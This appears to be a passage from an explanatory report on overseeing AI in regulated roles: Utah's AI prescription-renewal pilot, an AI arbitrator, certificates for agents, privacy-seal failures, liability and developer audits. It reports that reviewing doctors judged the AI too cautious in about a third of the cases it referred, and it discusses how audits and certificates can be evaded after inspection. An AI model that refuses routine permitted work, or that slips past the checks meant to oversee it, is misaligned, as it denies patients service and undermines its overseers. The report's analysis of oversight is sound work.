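### The dispute with Utah's medical board

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial and complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state added that practising specialists had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory.

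ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing the programme. The new overseers therefore had more expertise in software than the medical board but less in medicine. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

Doctors also objected to treating a prescription renewal as paperwork. The American College of Physicians argued that a request for more pills can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic's AI asks about symptoms, so it might also detect a decline, and some doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The trial could measure whether the AI does worse than doctors do in practice.

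The first results cover five months and come from Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. They wanted more information about the rest. The AI passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in about a third of them.

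Agreement rose to 97 per cent when a second doctor's opinion also counted. But the second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the figure. The doctors also worked from information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have approved the renewal without knowing that anything was missing. A better test would have doctors interview a random sample of patients themselves, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

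About three months into the trial, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, mention that the state had removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation.

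The trial was still in its first phase after seven months, so doctors still controlled individual renewals. Even so, Utah approved three more trials in October 2026, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One of them allows an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, initially under doctors' supervision (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions. The state brought in outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

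One long-term model in the state's slides would regulate an AI like a doctor, with federal evaluation of its training, a monitored "digital residency" and discipline afterwards. The first two steps carry over to AI fairly well, but software has no career to lose, so discipline would have to threaten the company's income or the people who run it.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

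The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, and both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises the claims, gives the parties a chance to correct the summary, and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

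American law generally protects arbitrators from lawsuits over their decisions, and courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds such as corruption or bias. A builder who loses $50,000 because the arbitrator misread an invoice will usually have to accept it. This was true before AI, so the new system doesn't take away a remedy, but it makes the human review more important.

Arbitration is also private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether that review is careful. An arbitrator who reads a fluent draft may find it easier to agree than to start again. The association could publish how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome, and have some of them decide a sample of cases before they see the draft.

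### Identity and certificates for agents

Licensing one firm at a time won't help an agent that deals with thousands of strangers' agents in a day. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that would let agents identify themselves and show what others have verified about them.

Suppose the woman with the mole uses an agent to send her medical records to a clinic's booking agent. Her agent first needs to confirm that a person or company is responsible for the booking agent. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, and compare it to the number plate that connects a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the name of that person or company private and reveal it only if something went wrong.

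The clinic's agent would also have an ID for the particular copy that is running. Two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and memories, so a good record for one may be weak evidence about the other. A certificate attached to the ID would contain a specific claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use.

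The user, the company running the agent or an outside auditor could issue the certificate, though a stranger has little reason to believe a company's claims about itself. If the system worked like website certificates, an auditor would inspect the agent and sign the certificate with a secret key. The patient's agent would confirm the signature with the auditor's public key. It would then require the clinic's agent to prove that the certificate is its own, and check whether the auditor had withdrawn it.

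Proving that a certificate still describes the agent is much harder, and Chan and colleagues leave it as an open question. The clinic could pass the inspection and change its agent's instructions the next day without changing its key. An auditor could make certificates expire quickly, or withdraw them whenever the model, instructions or tools change. But quick expiry requires frequent inspections, which cost money, and the auditor can't withdraw a certificate over a change it doesn't know about. Some claims may also be impossible to verify, such as a claim that an agent will never break a safety rule.

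Adoption is another obstacle, because an ID is useful only if other people's systems recognise it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. It also says that a single organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself as its agents start dealing with outsiders. A hospital can test its own agents but can't make every travel agency adopt the same standard. But it can require staff to approve risky actions, or make bookings that it can undo. Chan and colleagues point out that measures like these work even if nobody else adopts them.

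Identifying agents also creates risks for the people behind them. A leaked register could show which clinics a patient's agent had contacted. Chan and colleagues conclude that binding an agent to a legal identity may not be appropriate for every use.

### How privacy seals failed

A digital signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. This distinction mattered in the case of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, whose seal websites displayed to reassure visitors about their privacy policies. As Chan and colleagues recount, the company claimed to verify those policies but often did not check them. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

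A seal without checks can be worse than useless. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman that found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. This is probably because dubious websites, such as an unknown shop that plans to sell its customers' data, had more to gain from a seal than famous shops did.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are dishonest. If 60 per cent of the dishonest ones and 20 per cent of the honest ones buy a seal, 30 of the 220 websites with a seal (about 14 per cent) are dishonest. Of the 780 without one, 20 (under 3 per cent) are dishonest. A careful inspection would have made the seal a good signal in Spence's sense, because dishonest websites would have failed it.

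Certificates for agents could fail in the same way if the companies that want them also pay for them and can choose the most lenient issuer. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising the issuers and making them disclose how they check. It would also help to make issuers compensate people who suffer losses because of a false certificate. A company that had skipped 1,000 reviews would then have been liable for losses caused by any false certificates that resulted.

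### Liability and insurance

A court can make a company pay for its AI's mistakes only if someone sues and the law gives them a claim. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether Doctronic would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs a prescription. Courts had not settled this, mostly because nobody had brought a case.

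Under an older American rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer generally fulfils its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that the doctrine works differently when AI advises a doctor and when it advises a patient directly. If a patient gets advice only from a chatbot, there is no doctor to pass on the manufacturer's warning.

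Etkin and Joralemon also think doctors may have to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from AI. They cite a test in which ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart medicine. On their argument, even a doctor who never uses AI could be negligent for not asking patients about their use of it. Doctors would then have to catch a risk created by the company that runs the chatbot.

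Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. The insurer could act as a guardian because it loses money when the AI is wrong, but insurers know little about the risk so far. Suppose a serious mistake costs $1 million. The expected cost per renewal is $10 if one renewal in 100,000 goes that wrong, and $100 if one in 10,000 does. At either rate, 1,250 renewals would probably pass without a serious mistake, so such a run would hardly help the insurer set a price.

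Shared errors make the insurer's problem worse, because one bad update could produce claims from 1,000 clinics at once. The insurer might then cap its payments or exclude such events, which would leave affected patients without cover. Better records should help insurers set prices. Chan and colleagues suggest that data on how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could inform insurance.

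### Audits of the developers

Auditors can also examine the companies that build the models. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first in any state to require such audits. One audit of a developer could cover every clinic and shop that uses its model, while no licensing board could visit them all.

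Such an audit is a poor substitute for checking what happens to a particular customer. Laws on frontier developers mainly concern severe safety risks, and a company could manage those well while its shopping agent favoured a sponsor. Chan and colleagues add that checks on developers will miss problems if many users modify and run agents themselves. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that Shapiro found in accounting.

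### Whether the new guardians end the regress

Shapiro's argument that every guardian needs a guardian applies easily to Utah. A patient there depends on the AI, on Doctronic's doctors to review it, on the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to supervise Doctronic, and on outside evaluators to check the reported results. She can't judge any of them. If the evaluators only confirm that Doctronic reported its data correctly, they will also miss any symptom the AI never asked about. On this view, the state has added guardians without giving the patient a better reason to trust the last one.

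The counterargument is that software can be checked without relying on the company's records. The state could invent 1,000 patients, some taking dangerous combinations of drugs, and run them through the system after every update. A university and an insurer could run their own tests and publish the results. The patient would still need to trust somebody, but a tester who hid a failure would risk exposure by the others. TRUSTe's critics worked in much this way. Edelman didn't need the company's permission to study the websites it had certified, but the critics' experience also shows that exposure can take years.

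The second argument is stronger for mistakes that testers can readily check, such as prescribing a dangerous drug combination, than for an arbitrator's judgement or a lawyer's choice of strategy, on which competent testers might disagree. Even for prescriptions, the argument is mostly about tests the state could run rather than tests it is known to have run.

Pharmacists may be the most useful guardians in Utah's trial, because they don't depend only on Doctronic's records. The company must tell them which renewals came from its AI, and they can send any of those renewals back to a doctor. They also have their own licences to protect, and they may know the customer.
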